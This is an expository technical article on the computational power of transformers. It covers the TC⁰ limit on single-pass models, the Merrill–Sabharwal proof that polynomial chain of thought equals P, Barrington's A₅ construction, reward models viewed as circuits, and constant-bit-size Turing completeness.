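# How chain of thought, looping and added depth let transformers compute and check more than a single pass can

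## What one pass through a fixed-depth transformer can compute

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that turns a text into a list of vectors, passes the list through a stack of layers, and then produces a prediction. Researchers use complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time, memory or parallel hardware they need, to study what such a network can compute, however well it is trained. The central result is that a transformer that answers after one pass through its layers can solve only problems in a small class called TC⁰. Some simple-sounding tasks, such as tracking five objects through a long shuffle, appear to lie outside that class.

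The limit comes from the fixed number of layers, so every way around it adds sequential steps. A model can write out intermediate steps and reread them before it answers, or run the same layers repeatedly, with more rounds for longer inputs. The limit also matters for models that grade other models' answers, because some produce a score in one pass and others write out reasoning first.

### Layers, attention and the single pass

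The input is a string of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the standard description, which Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) give in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, the input layer assigns each token a vector that depends on the token and on its position. Every later layer takes n vectors and returns n vectors, in two moves. The first is attention: at each position the layer compares the vector there with the vectors at the other positions, gives each of them a weight, and takes the weighted average. In symbols, an attention head computes at position i

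aᵢ = Σⱼ s(hᵢ, hⱼ) · hⱼ / Zᵢ, with Zᵢ = Σⱼ s(hᵢ, hⱼ),

where hⱼ is the vector at position j and s is a similarity score. The second move applies a small feedforward network to each position separately. After the last layer, an output step takes one vector, usually the one at the final position, and turns it into either a single number (in a classifier) or a next token (in a language model).

A single pass runs the input through the layers once and reads off the answer at the end, without generating any tokens in between. Within a layer, the computation at one position doesn't depend on that layer's output at any other, so a parallel chip can work on all n positions at once. This is a large part of why transformers are practical to train at scale. An older recurrent network processes one token at a time and carries a state forward, so it takes n sequential steps on an input of length n. A transformer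 has constant depth, which means that one with 32 layers takes 32 sequential steps whether the input has ten tokens or a hundred thousand.

### Circuits and complexity classes

The natural model for one pass through a fixed-depth transformer is a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates without loops that takes n bits as input and outputs an answer. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth measures running time on a parallel computer, since all the gates at one level can compute at the same time.

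A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. If the circuits in a family may differ arbitrarily, the family can "solve" problems that no computer can solve, because someone could hard-wire the right answer into the circuit for each length. Uniformity rules this out by requiring that one simple procedure build the circuit for every n. This requirement is reasonable for transformers too, because their weights are the same for every prompt length.

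The relevant complexity classes form the chain TC⁰ ⊆ NC¹ ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ NC ⊆ P, where each class contains the one before it. All the circuits have polynomial size, meaning the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

| Class | What its problems require | A typical member |
|---|---|---|
| TC⁰ | Constant depth; AND, OR, NOT and majority gates with any number of inputs | Parity of a bit string |
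| NC¹ | Depth of order log n; gates with at most two inputs | The A₅ task (complete) |
| L | A sequential machine with about log n bits of working memory | Connectivity in undirected graphs (complete) |
| NL | The same memory, plus the ability to guess | Reachability in directed graphs (complete) |
| NC | Depth of order (log n)ᵈ for some fixed d | Determinant of a matrix |
| P | Polynomial time on an ordinary sequential machine | Horn-clause satisfiability (complete) |

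A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The class TCᵈ allows these gates and lets the depth grow like (log n)ᵈ. The union of these classes over all d is again NC.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be converted into it with very little computation. Complete problems are the hardest in their class. If a constant-depth TC⁰ circuit family solved even one NC¹-complete problem, all of NC¹ would be in TC⁰.

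### Why the depth stays constant

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that transformers are in TC⁰, in the form that most later work uses. It assumes log precision, meaning that on an input of n tokens, each vector inside the model has O(log n) bits. That is enough for one position to point to another, but not enough to store the whole input in one vector. Real hardware uses a fixed 16 or 32 bits per number, so for long inputs the assumption allows more precision than real hardware provides.

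The proof goes layer by layer and relies mainly on lookup tables. A function of c·log n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can list them all, with one AND gate for each input and one OR gate for each output bit. This takes depth 3 however complicated the function is. With n = 1,024 and c = 2, the table has about a million rows. Such a circuit would be impractical to build, but it meets the definition because its size is polynomial in n.

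The table covers everything in a layer that involves only one or two vectors. It fails for the sums in attention, which run over all n positions and so depend on far too many bits. This is where majority gates come in: with them, a circuit can add n such numbers (with rounding) in some constant depth, which Merrill and Sabharwal write as d⊕. A layer then costs 3 levels for the similarity scores, d⊕ for the normalising sum Zᵢ, 3 for the weighted terms, d⊕ for adding those up, and 3 for the feedforward part. Together with 3 levels for the input layer, a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth

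3 + (9 + 2d⊕)·d.

This expression does not depend on the prompt length n, so for 32 layers it equals 291 + 64d⊕ whether the prompt has a hundred tokens or a million. The more laborious half of the paper proves that the circuits are uniform, meaning that a machine with O(log n) bits of memory can print the circuit for any given n.

The limit still holds when the model uses much finer arithmetic. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) shows that a transformer remains in TC⁰ even if its numbers have polynomially many bits. Lookup tables for such numbers would be far too large, so the proof instead uses known constant-depth circuits for adding, multiplying and dividing long integers, and computes exponentials and square roots from truncated Taylor series. For an idealised kind of attention, which averages over only the highest-scoring positions, the result holds without any rounding,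 provided that the weights are rational and the model has no layer normalisation (a rescaling step that real transformers include).

Coarser arithmetic makes the model weaker. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with a constant number of bits, transformers drop to AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. Such a model cannot even spread its attention evenly over a long input. Results for low precision depend on where the rounding happens. In *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023) let the model compute averages exactly and round only afterwards, and obtained a logic with counting. This logic is still strictly weaker than TC⁰, since it cannot define the set of strings with a run of zeros followed by an equally long run of ones.

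Attention itself is not the cause of this limit. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved the same upper bound for S4 and Mamba, two architectures that look recurrent but were designed to train in parallel. This fits the speculation in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

### Three tasks

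Three problems serve as test cases for what lies beyond TC⁰, one for each of three larger classes.

The A₅ task is the standard hard test of state tracking, which means following a state through a sequence of updates. A₅ is the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects, those that an even number of swaps can produce. The input is a list of these permutations, and the output is their product, the single permutation that results from applying them in order. Two permutations are enough to show the difficulty. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) uses σ₀, which swaps 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and σ₁, which sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 1. A string of zeros and ones gives the order in which to apply them, and the task is to find where object 1 ends up. It ends up at place 2 if σ₀ is followed by σ₁, but at place 4 if σ₁ comes first, so counting how often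 each permutation occurs is not enough to find the answer.

The permutation problem also applies to less artificial tasks. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses permutation tracking as its only test problem because, with five or more objects, every other state-tracking task in the same family converts into it. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal convert the permutation problem into chess. They put a rook and four queens on the back rank and write each move as a pair of squares, source and target; a fixed sequence of twelve moves then swaps two of the pieces. A model that always computed the final position correctly would therefore also solve the permutation problem. Ordinary chess notation, which names the piece, may make the tracking easier, though.

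Directed reachability is the problem of deciding whether a graph with one-way edges has a path from one given vertex to another. It is NL-complete. A machine that can guess needs only logarithmic memory to solve it, because it stores only its current vertex and the number of steps it has taken.

Horn-clause satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a set of facts, rules ("if a and b, then c") and prohibitions ("not both c and d") can all hold at once. The obvious method is to start from the facts, apply the rules until nothing new follows, and then check whether any prohibition is violated. If every rule had a single premise, the problem would be equivalent to reachability. Rules with two premises make it P-complete, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) note in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. Complexity theorists expect that no parallel method can speed up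 P-complete problems much.

### Why parity is easy and A₅ is hard

Tracking a light switch is also state tracking. Each token either flips the switch (1) or leaves it alone (0), and the final state is the parity of the number of flips. A recurrent network would compute this one token at a time, but a threshold circuit can process all the tokens in parallel. For each odd number k, one gate tests whether at least k inputs are 1 and another tests whether at most k are. An AND gate joins each pair, and one OR gate combines the results. The depth is 3 for any number of inputs, and a circuit for 1,000 inputs needs 1,501 gates. This works because flips commute, so the final state depends only on how many there are.

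TC⁰ circuits can multiply out a sequence of group elements even in some groups whose elements do not all commute. For example, turning a triangle by a third and flipping it over do not commute, because a turn made after a flip goes the other way round. A circuit can still compute the result of a sequence of turns and flips in two rounds of counting. The first round finds, for every turn at once, whether an odd or even number of flips came before it. The second counts forward turns minus backward turns, modulo 3. Groups that break down in this way, through a fixed number of stages whose pieces commute, are called solvable. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) states two classical theorems, which show that multiplying out a sequence of elements is in TC⁰ for every solvable group and NC¹-complete for every non-solvable group.

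The second of these is a theorem that David Barrington published in 1989, and A₅ is the smallest group to which it applies. The proof converts any circuit of AND and NOT gates, each with at most two inputs, into a list of permutations, each chosen by looking at one input bit. The product of the list leaves everything in place when the circuit outputs 0 and equals some chosen five-cycle (a permutation that moves all five objects round in a ring) when it outputs 1. A single input bit needs one permutation, and NOT needs one extra multiplication. For AND, suppose that one list yields the five-cycle γ when the first input is true, and another yields δ when the second is. The combined list is the first list, the second, a version of the first that yields γ⁻¹ instead of γ, and a version of the second that yields δ⁻¹ instead of δ. Its product is γδγ⁻¹δ⁻¹ if both inputs are true. If either input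 is false, the two factors that depend on it become the identity and the other two cancel, so the product leaves everything in place.

The construction works only if γδγ⁻¹δ⁻¹ is not the identity. In a commutative group it is always the identity, and in a solvable group it becomes the identity after enough nesting, which loses the information. With permutations of five objects, one can choose γ = (1 2 3 4 5) and δ = (1 3 5 4 2). Applied from left to right, γδγ⁻¹δ⁻¹ is then (1 3 2 5 4), another five-cycle, so the construction can continue through every level of the circuit. Each AND gate makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth d gives a list of length about 4ᵈ. When d is c·log₂ n, that length is n²ᶜ, which is still polynomial. Any problem in NC¹ can therefore be reduced to composing a polynomial-length list of permutations of five objects.

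### What is proven and what is conjectured

Under the stated assumptions, a single-pass transformer of constant depth provably stays inside TC⁰. The A₅ task is only conjectured to lie outside TC⁰. This would follow from TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal point out that no polynomial-time problem has been proved to lie outside TC⁰, and Kolaitis and Sengupta, writing in August 2026, still list TC⁰ = P as an open possibility. By contrast, AC⁰, which lacks majority gates, provably cannot compute majority or parity.

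"Cannot" therefore means "cannot unless these classes coincide", and the assumption differs by task. It is TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ for A₅, TC⁰ ≠ NL for directed reachability, and TC⁰ ≠ P for Horn clauses. Because the classes are nested, the last is the weakest assumption. If TC⁰ = NC¹, the A₅ task would be in TC⁰, but the Horn clause task could still be outside it.

Even if the unproven conjectures hold, the claim covers only exact solutions, which are correct on every input, and inputs of unbounded length. When length is bounded, a moderate number of layers can be enough. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculate that 32 layers suffice to recognise any regular language (a family that includes yes-or-no versions of the A₅ task) on strings of up to 107 tokens, and to decide connectivity in graphs of up to 128 vertices. With 80 layers, the limits rise to about 440,000 tokens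 and 2.1 billion vertices. These results show that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal tested what models learn in practice by training transformers, S4, Mamba and recurrent networks to give the running product after every element of a sequence. They recorded the fewest layers that reached 90 per cent accuracy at each length, using three groups of 60 elements each so that the tasks would differ only in their algebra. A recurrent network with one layer learned all three at every length tested. On A₅, the transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, in line with the theory. But they also needed more layers on A₄ × ℤ₅, which is non-commutative but solvable, so its products can be computed in TC⁰. Either transformers cannot express everything in TC⁰, or a constant-depth solution exists and training fails to find it; the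 experiment does not show which. The results are good evidence that sequential tasks are hard for shallow models in practice, but weaker evidence that the difficulty begins at the boundary between TC⁰ and NC¹.

### A reward model as a circuit

Developers use reward models to train language models and to choose among their answers. A scalar reward model takes a question with a proposed answer and returns a numerical score. It is usually a language model modified to output a single number instead of a next-token prediction. This is almost exactly the kind of transformer in Chiang's theorem, which has one scalar output, computed at the last position, and accepts an input when that output is positive and rejects it when negative. A scalar reward model of fixed depth is therefore a TC⁰ circuit, where n is the combined length of the question and answer.

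The A₅ task needs only a small change to apply to a reward model. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* states Barrington's theorem for the problem of deciding whether a list of permutations multiplies out to the identity, which is NC¹-complete. A reward model would have to solve this problem to check a claim that a series of shuffles puts everything back where it started. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no reward model of fixed depth scores all such claims correctly at every length, however many examples it has trained on. This limit applies to claims presented without working, and showing the working can make an answer much easier to check.

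A generative verifier, a language model that gives its verdict as text, falls under the same bound if it answers "Yes" or "No" at once. The verdict is then the first token it generates, and Merrill and Sabharwal remark in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that predicting the next word is classification with many classes, so their theorem carries over. The bound still applies if the probability of "Yes" is used as a score, since that probability comes from the same pass. Merrill and Sabharwal add that the theorem stops applying once the model conditions on its own earlier output, which a verifier does if it writes even a few lines before its verdict.

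## Polynomially many written steps reach exactly P

Each token that a model writes and rereads takes one more pass through its layers, so a chain of thought adds sequential steps without adding depth to the network. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that with a polynomial number of these steps, transformers of constant depth can solve every problem in P and nothing outside it. As far as they knew, this was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class.

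### The theorem

Let f be the function that a transformer computes in a single pass, which takes a string of tokens and returns one next token. A chain of thought applies f repeatedly and appends each result to the string:

f⁰(x) = x, and fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

where the dot joins two strings. CoT(t) is the class of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens on inputs of length n, the last of which gives the verdict.

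The theorem compares this class with what Turing machines can do. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a sequential computer, has a finite set of internal states and one or more tapes divided into cells. Each tape has a head that rests on one cell. At every step, the machine looks up its state and the symbols under its heads in a fixed table of rules. The table gives the next state, the symbols to write, and whether each head moves left or right. TIME(t) is the class of problems a Turing machine can solve in O(t) steps, and SPACE(s) is the class it can solve with O(s) cells of tape.

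Merrill and Sabharwal proved three inclusions:

- TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t)
- CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²), up to logarithmic factors
- CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

The equality with P follows from the two time bounds. If a problem is in P, some Turing machine solves it in about nᶜ steps for a fixed c, so some transformer solves it with about nᶜ written tokens. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes nᶜ tokens in about n²ᶜ steps (for c ≥ 1), which is still polynomial. Both the exponent c and the transformer vary with the problem, the transformer because its weights contain the rules of one particular machine.

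This equality doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, but the claim that written steps add power still rests on TC⁰ ≠ P.

### How written tokens replace a tape

The harder part is showing that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine at a rate of one token per step. The main difficulty is storing the tape, because a machine that runs for n² steps can fill n² cells, while each vector inside the transformer holds only O(log n) bits.

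Merrill and Sabharwal therefore have each written token record one transition of the machine: the state it entered, the symbols it wrote, and the direction each head moved. The vocabulary stays finite because a machine has finitely many states, symbols and directions. The tape isn't stored anywhere, but the model only has to reconstruct the cell under each head to produce the next token. For a machine with one work tape, a single pass does this as follows.

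1. **Get the state.** The most recent token records it.
2. **Find the head.** The head starts at cell 0, so its position h is the sum of all its moves so far, with +1 for right and −1 for left. Attention computes averages, not sums, so an attention head that weights i tokens equally returns h/i. Another attention head computes 1/i, by averaging a value that is 1 at the start of the text and 0 everywhere else.
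3. **Look up the symbol.** A further attention head finds the latest token that recorded a write at position h, and returns the symbol in that record.
4. **Apply the rule.** There are finitely many pairs of state and symbol, so a feedforward network of fixed size can hold the whole table. Its output is the next token.

All of this takes a constant number of layers, however long the machine has been running. If the machine has several tapes, the model finds the head and looks up the symbol on all of them in parallel. The lookup is simpler for the input tape because its symbols never change, so the symbol at cell h is always the h-th input token. Once the machine halts, the model writes out the result, one token per symbol.

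The lookup has to recognise when two positions are equal, but averaging divides each position by the number of tokens so far. Position 3 appears as 3/10 after ten tokens and as 3/7 after seven, so comparing these fractions directly would miss the match.

### The layer-norm hash

Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, a component that transformers already have. In its simplest form it takes a vector, subtracts the mean of the entries from each of them, and rescales the result to length 1. They define the layer-norm hash as

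φ(x, y) = layer_norm(x, y, −x, −y).

The four entries sum to zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing and only the rescaling matters. For the pair h/i and 1/i, it gives

φ(h/i, 1/i) = (h, 1, −h, −1) / √(2h² + 2).

The token count i has cancelled out. After ten tokens, position 3 gives the vector (0.3, 0.1, −0.3, −0.1), which has length 0.447. After seven tokens it gives (0.429, 0.143, −0.429, −0.143), which has length 0.639. Dividing each vector by its length turns both into (0.671, 0.224, −0.671, −0.224). As i grows, the point (h/i, 1/i) moves towards the origin along a straight line whose direction depends only on h, and rescaling keeps only that direction.

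Attention compares two vectors through their inner product. For the hashes of positions q and k, this is

φ_q · φ_k = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)).

Setting the right-hand side to 1 and squaring gives (q − k)² = 0, so the product reaches its maximum of 1 only when the positions are equal. If the head is at position 3, an earlier write at position 3 scores 10/10 = 1. A write at position 4 scores 13/√170, or about 0.997, one at position 2 scores 0.990, and one at position 0 scores 0.316. Attention that puts all its weight on the highest score therefore selects the exact match.

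The margin becomes very small for distant cells. Merrill and Sabharwal show that the product for positions i and i − 1 falls short of 1 by at least 1/(2i⁴), and the true shortfall is close to that. For positions 99 and 100 it is about five billionths. Representing it takes roughly 4·log₂ i bits, so the construction needs precision that grows with the logarithm of the length. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, numbers just below 1 are 2⁻²⁴ apart, so the product for positions 64 and 65 already rounds to 1 and the model can't distinguish the two cells.

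The lookup must also return only the latest write when the head has visited a cell more than once. The construction gives every token a small penalty that decreases with its place in the sequence, so that attention selects the latest of several matching tokens. The penalty must be small enough not to override a difference in cell position. At the tenth token it is at most about 0.000012, compared with a margin of 0.00005. The model can compute the penalty from 1/i, 1/(i − 1), 1/(i − 2) and 1/(i − 3), each of which is an attention average.

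When the tape head reaches a cell for the first time, there is no match to find, but attention still returns something. The lookup therefore returns the hash of the position it found along with the symbol, and the model treats the cell as blank if that hash differs from the new cell's hash. An average over several wrong positions can't produce the right hash. The head moves one cell at a time, so all the cells it has visited lie on the same side of the new one, and the average of their hashes falls on that same side of the new cell's hash.

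### Tracing a two-bit counter

A small machine shows the lookup at work. It counts upwards in binary on two cells of a tape that starts out blank, with the low bit in cell 0 and the high bit in cell 1. A blank cell counts as 0. The machine has three working states:

- In the state *add*, the head is on cell 0. If it reads 0, it writes 1, moves right and enters *pass*. If it reads 1, it writes 0, moves right and enters *carry*.
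- In *pass*, it leaves the bit in cell 1 unchanged, moves left and returns to *add*.
- In *carry*, it changes a 0 in cell 1 to 1, moves left and returns to *add*. If it finds a 1 there, the counter is full and the machine halts.

The first five written tokens are as follows.

| Token | State before | Head at | Source of the symbol | Symbol read | Record in the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | add | cell 0 | none (new cell) | 0 | wrote 1, moved right, now *pass* |
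| 2 | pass | cell 1 | none (new cell) | 0 | wrote 0, moved left, now *add* |
| 3 | add | cell 0 | token 1 | 1 | wrote 0, moved right, now *carry* |
| 4 | carry | cell 1 | token 2 | 0 | wrote 1, moved left, now *add* |
| 5 | add | cell 0 | token 3 | 0 | wrote 1, moved right, now *pass* |

Before the model writes token 4, the recorded moves are +1, −1 and +1. Their average is 1/3, and 1/i is also 1/3 (counting only these three tokens), so the hash is φ(1/3, 1/3) = (½, ½, −½, −½). Token 2 recorded a write the machine made after one move right. Its hash, φ(1, 1), is the same vector, so it scores 1. Tokens 1 and 3 recorded writes at cell 0, whose hash is (0, 0.707, 0, −0.707), so they score 0.707. The lookup therefore returns the 0 from token 2.

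Before token 5, the tape head is back on cell 0, and tokens 1 and 3 both score 1. Token 1 recorded a 1 and token 3 recorded a 0. The penalty makes the attention head pick token 3, so the model correctly reads 0. Without the penalty, the attention head would return the average of the two, which isn't a symbol. The counter starts at 0 and rises to 1 after token 2, 2 after token 4, and 3 after token 5.

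### Why polynomially many steps stay inside P

To bound the time from above, we can have a Turing machine carry out the transformer's arithmetic. The transformer makes one pass for each of the n input tokens and t written tokens. In each pass, attention compares the current position with at most n + t stored ones. Each comparison adds and multiplies numbers with O(log(n + t)) bits, which takes polylogarithmic time. Ignoring polylogarithmic factors, the total time is therefore about (n + t)², which has the same order as n² + t². With 1,000 input tokens and 9,000 written ones, each attention head makes at most 100 million comparisons.

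The bound on space uses the TC⁰ result for a single pass. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in L, so a machine can compute the next token with O(log(n + t)) bits of working memory. It stores the t written tokens and, for each new token, recomputes everything else in the same working memory. This is slow, but it needs only about t + log n cells. The space bound is the more informative one for very short chains, because it implies that a transformer that writes only O(log n) tokens can solve only problems in L.

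Merrill and Sabharwal considered this space bound nearly the best that anyone could prove at the time. Since TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t), a smaller bound for chain of thought would also hold for every Turing machine that runs in time t, and the best general bound for those machines, from 1977, was t/log t. Williams has since shown that space of order √(t log t) is enough to simulate t steps, as Li and Wang note in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025), so this obstacle is now much weaker. His theorem doesn't immediately improve the bound for chain of thought, because applying it to the time bound of t² gives a space of about t again.

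### What the construction assumes

The upper bounds apply to both standard transformers and the modified ones in the construction. The Turing machine simulation relies on four assumptions that real models don't fully meet.

One idealisation is saturated attention, which averages over only the highest-scoring positions. Real models use softmax, which gives some weight to every position, so a lookup over a long text would mix in symbols from the wrong cells. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, offer one fix. In 32-bit arithmetic, e⁻²⁵⁶ rounds to exactly zero, so softmax puts all its weight on one position if that position's score leads all the others by at least 256. The argument depends on how the software computes softmax, and they don't claim that production systems meet all the conditions. They also describe a 2026 result by Jiang and colleagues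 that doesn't need hard attention, but its context can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta list that result under logarithmic precision, whereas Zhou and Lu class its precision as unbounded.

The theorem also assumes a slightly different form of layer normalisation from the usual one. Many current transformers normalise the entire vector before each sublayer, but the hash requires normalising a few chosen entries by themselves. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore allow a linear projection before the normalisation, which they call projected pre-norm.

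The construction also uses strict causal masking, which lets a token attend to earlier tokens but not to itself. In standard models, a token can also attend to itself. The proof needs the stricter rule to restrict the lookup to earlier tokens.

Finally, the precision has to grow like log(n + t). The construction works with or without positional encodings (vectors that mark each token's position), because the model can compute 1/i itself. But if a model has neither growing precision nor positional encodings, written steps may add almost nothing. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for the original transformer design, which has a separate stack of layers for reading the input. In fixed-precision arithmetic, a sum stops changing after enough copies of the same number have been added, so these models can count each kind of token only up to some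 cap. They can check that a text contains exactly five *a*'s, but not that it has more *a*'s than *b*'s, however many tokens they write. If their output goes on forever, it ends in a loop in which no token occurs twice. Most large language models have only the decoder half of this design and do use information about position, so the result doesn't conflict with the theorem about P.

### Turing completeness with a constant number of bits

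Li and Wang proved that for any Turing machine, there is a transformer that can simulate it on inputs of any length if the context window is long enough. The number of parameters and the number of bits in each stay fixed however long the input is. In this sense, transformers of constant bit size are Turing complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can.

The construction replaces the tape with a queue. At each step, a Post machine removes a symbol from the front of a queue and adds one at the back. It can imitate a Turing machine by keeping the tape in the queue and rotating the queue until the right cell reaches the front. A context window of s tokens behaves like such a queue, because each new token pushes the oldest one out. The next token depends only on the newest token, which records the machine's state, and the oldest, which holds the symbol at the front.

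One layer with one attention head is enough for this. The positional encoding assigns 2 to the oldest token in the window, 1 to the newest and 0 to all the others, and the head attends to the token with the highest value. The head does not add up moves or compare positions, so the gap between the best score and the next is the same for every window length. Handling longer inputs only requires changing the distance at which the positional encoding places the 2. Li and Wang still use hard attention, and they leave out layer normalisation for simplicity.

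Moving the Turing machine's head left can require rotating the entire queue, so the chain of thought grows to O(t·s) tokens for t machine steps. A follow-up, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), describes this slowdown as prohibitively large for many problems. According to Zhou and Lu, the follow-up reduces the number of tokens per machine step to O(s^(1/k)), for any fixed k, by using more attention heads or layers. For a machine with a million cells, k = 2 reduces the tokens per step from about a million to about a thousand, ignoring constant factors.

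### Why forgetting tokens can take a model beyond P

Li and Wang also showed that, for any s that is at least n, their transformers with a window of O(s) tokens can solve exactly the problems in SPACE(s). With windows of polynomial length, they can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains P, and most complexity theorists believe that it is much larger. One PSPACE-complete problem is deciding whether a puzzle in the warehouse game Sokoban has a solution.

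This doesn't contradict the theorem about P, because the two results treat old tokens differently. In Merrill and Sabharwal's setting, every written token stays in the context, so a model with a polynomial-length context can write only polynomially many tokens, and the time bound puts any problem it solves in P. Zhou and Lu, who credit this limit to Yang and colleagues (2025), conclude that chain of thought that keeps its full history in a polynomial-length context can't solve all of PSPACE unless P = PSPACE.

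In Li and Wang's setting, old tokens drop out of the window so the model can keep writing. A window of 100 tokens with only two possible symbols has 2¹⁰⁰ different contents, so a chain can run for about 10³⁰ steps before it has to repeat itself. Context length limits memory, and the number of written tokens limits time. With polynomially many tokens, the problem stays in P whether or not the old ones remain visible, so dropping old tokens helps only if the chain is longer than polynomial.

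Both constructions still need a longer context for longer inputs. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that such results describe a family of models, much like a family of circuits with one member for each input length. A deployed model has a fixed window and fixed precision, so the system's power depends on what its software does when the window is full. If the software replaces old text with a summary of bounded length, the system has only constant memory, so it can recognise only regular languages and can't check a binary addition of arbitrary length. If the window slides along a queue of tokens and the model adds each new token at the end, the system is as powerful as a Turing machine with linear memory. If the model can read and write external storage, the system can be Turing complete.

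This objection doesn't affect the equality with P, which concerns how the necessary resources grow with the input. But the objection does mean that the theorem doesn't describe a particular deployed model, whose window can hold only so many written steps before the software has to discard or compress some of them.

### Existence and learning

For every problem in P, the theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist. The proof sets them by hand, building the rules of a Turing machine that solves the problem into the feedforward network. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their upper bounds limit every transformer of the kind they define, however it got its weights, but that the simulation doesn't imply that training will find weights that use written steps well.

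The model doesn't strictly need new weights for every problem. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) constructs a single transformer that can compute any computable function if the prompt contains the right program. Li and Wang's construction can do the same by simulating a universal Turing machine, which takes another machine's description as part of its input. But *Ask, and it shall be given* includes the same caution that the existence of such a transformer doesn't necessarily mean a transformer effectively learns to simulate programs.

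The tokens in these proofs are also very different from the reasoning that language models write. Each one records exactly a machine's state, a symbol and a move. A model that reasons in ordinary language has to learn another way to keep track of intermediate results and keep them correct. The simulation has no tolerance for mistakes, because the head's position is the sum of all the recorded moves, and a single wrong move would shift it at every later step.

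Even a model with ideal weights could be too slow to use. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for polynomially many passes is probably intractable in practice. For an input of n = 10,000 tokens, a chain of n² steps would be 100 million tokens long.

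## How many written steps a problem needs

The theorem about P allows chains of any polynomial length, but in practice it matters a lot whether a problem takes n written tokens or n². Very short chains add almost nothing, while a chain about as long as the input is enough for state tracking.

### Logarithmic chains

The space bound of t + log n places a transformer that writes O(log n) tokens in L. In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether such a model could solve L-complete problems, such as connectivity in undirected graphs, though they knew of no concrete problem where so few steps would help. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, they prove a tighter bound of TC⁰, the same as for a single pass, and credit the improvement to Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*.

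The proof works because there are so few short chains that a circuit can try them all. Suppose the input has n = 1,024 tokens and the model writes log₂ n = 10 tokens, each a 0 or a 1. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible chains. For each position in each candidate chain, the circuit runs a copy of the single-pass circuit on the input plus the candidate's earlier tokens. It then checks whether the model would write the candidate's next token. The model always picks its top-scoring token, so exactly one candidate passes all ten checks, and the circuit outputs that candidate's last token. All the copies run in parallel, so the depth stays constant.

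The conclusion also holds for a realistic vocabulary. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ chains of length 10, which no hardware could enumerate. But the number of chains of length log₂ n is about n^15.6, which is still polynomial in n. The argument fails once the chain grows faster than log n. For example, a chain of n binary tokens has 2ⁿ candidates. A logarithmic chain can't solve the A₅ task unless TC⁰ = NC¹, but the proof doesn't cover longer chains, such as one of (log n)² tokens.

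### Linear, quadratic and polynomial chains

Linear chains are enough for every regular language, meaning any language that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of finitely many. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that simulates the automaton on an input of n symbols by writing n + 1 tokens. The first n tokens each record a state, and the last records whether the automaton accepts the string. To find each new state, the model reads the current state from its latest token, uses the layer-norm hash to fetch the next input symbol, and looks up the pair in a table in its feedforward network. For the A₅ task, the states are the 60 even permutations and the chain is the running product.

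A linear chain can also carry out any other computation that a Turing machine can do in linear time. But the upper bounds show that it probably can't recognise every context-free language, a family that includes languages with nested structures such as matched brackets. If it could, every context-free language could be recognised in roughly n² time, whereas the best known general algorithms take about n^2.37.

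For directed reachability, Merrill and Sabharwal gave a chain of O(n²) tokens. Depth-first search takes linear time on a machine that can jump to any memory cell, but n² time on a Turing machine, which has to move along its tape to reach a cell. Merrill and Sabharwal suspected that a transformer could manage with fewer steps, and Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, found a chain of O(E log V) tokens for a graph with E edges and V vertices. It writes out a breadth-first search, which explores the graph outwards from the starting vertex and keeps a queue of vertices still to visit. A tape head would have to travel back and forth between the ends of that queue, whereas attention can reach any earlier token directly. The input lists each edge as a pair of numbers with about log V digits, so this chain is longer than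 the input by at most a constant factor. However, the result allows a different transformer for each input length, which Merrill and Sabharwal's model does not.

P-complete problems, like all problems in P, need at most polynomially many steps, but they don't necessarily need a long chain. The circuit value problem, which asks for the output of a given circuit on given inputs, is P-complete, yet a model can solve it by writing down the value of each gate in order, with a chain about as long as the description of the circuit.

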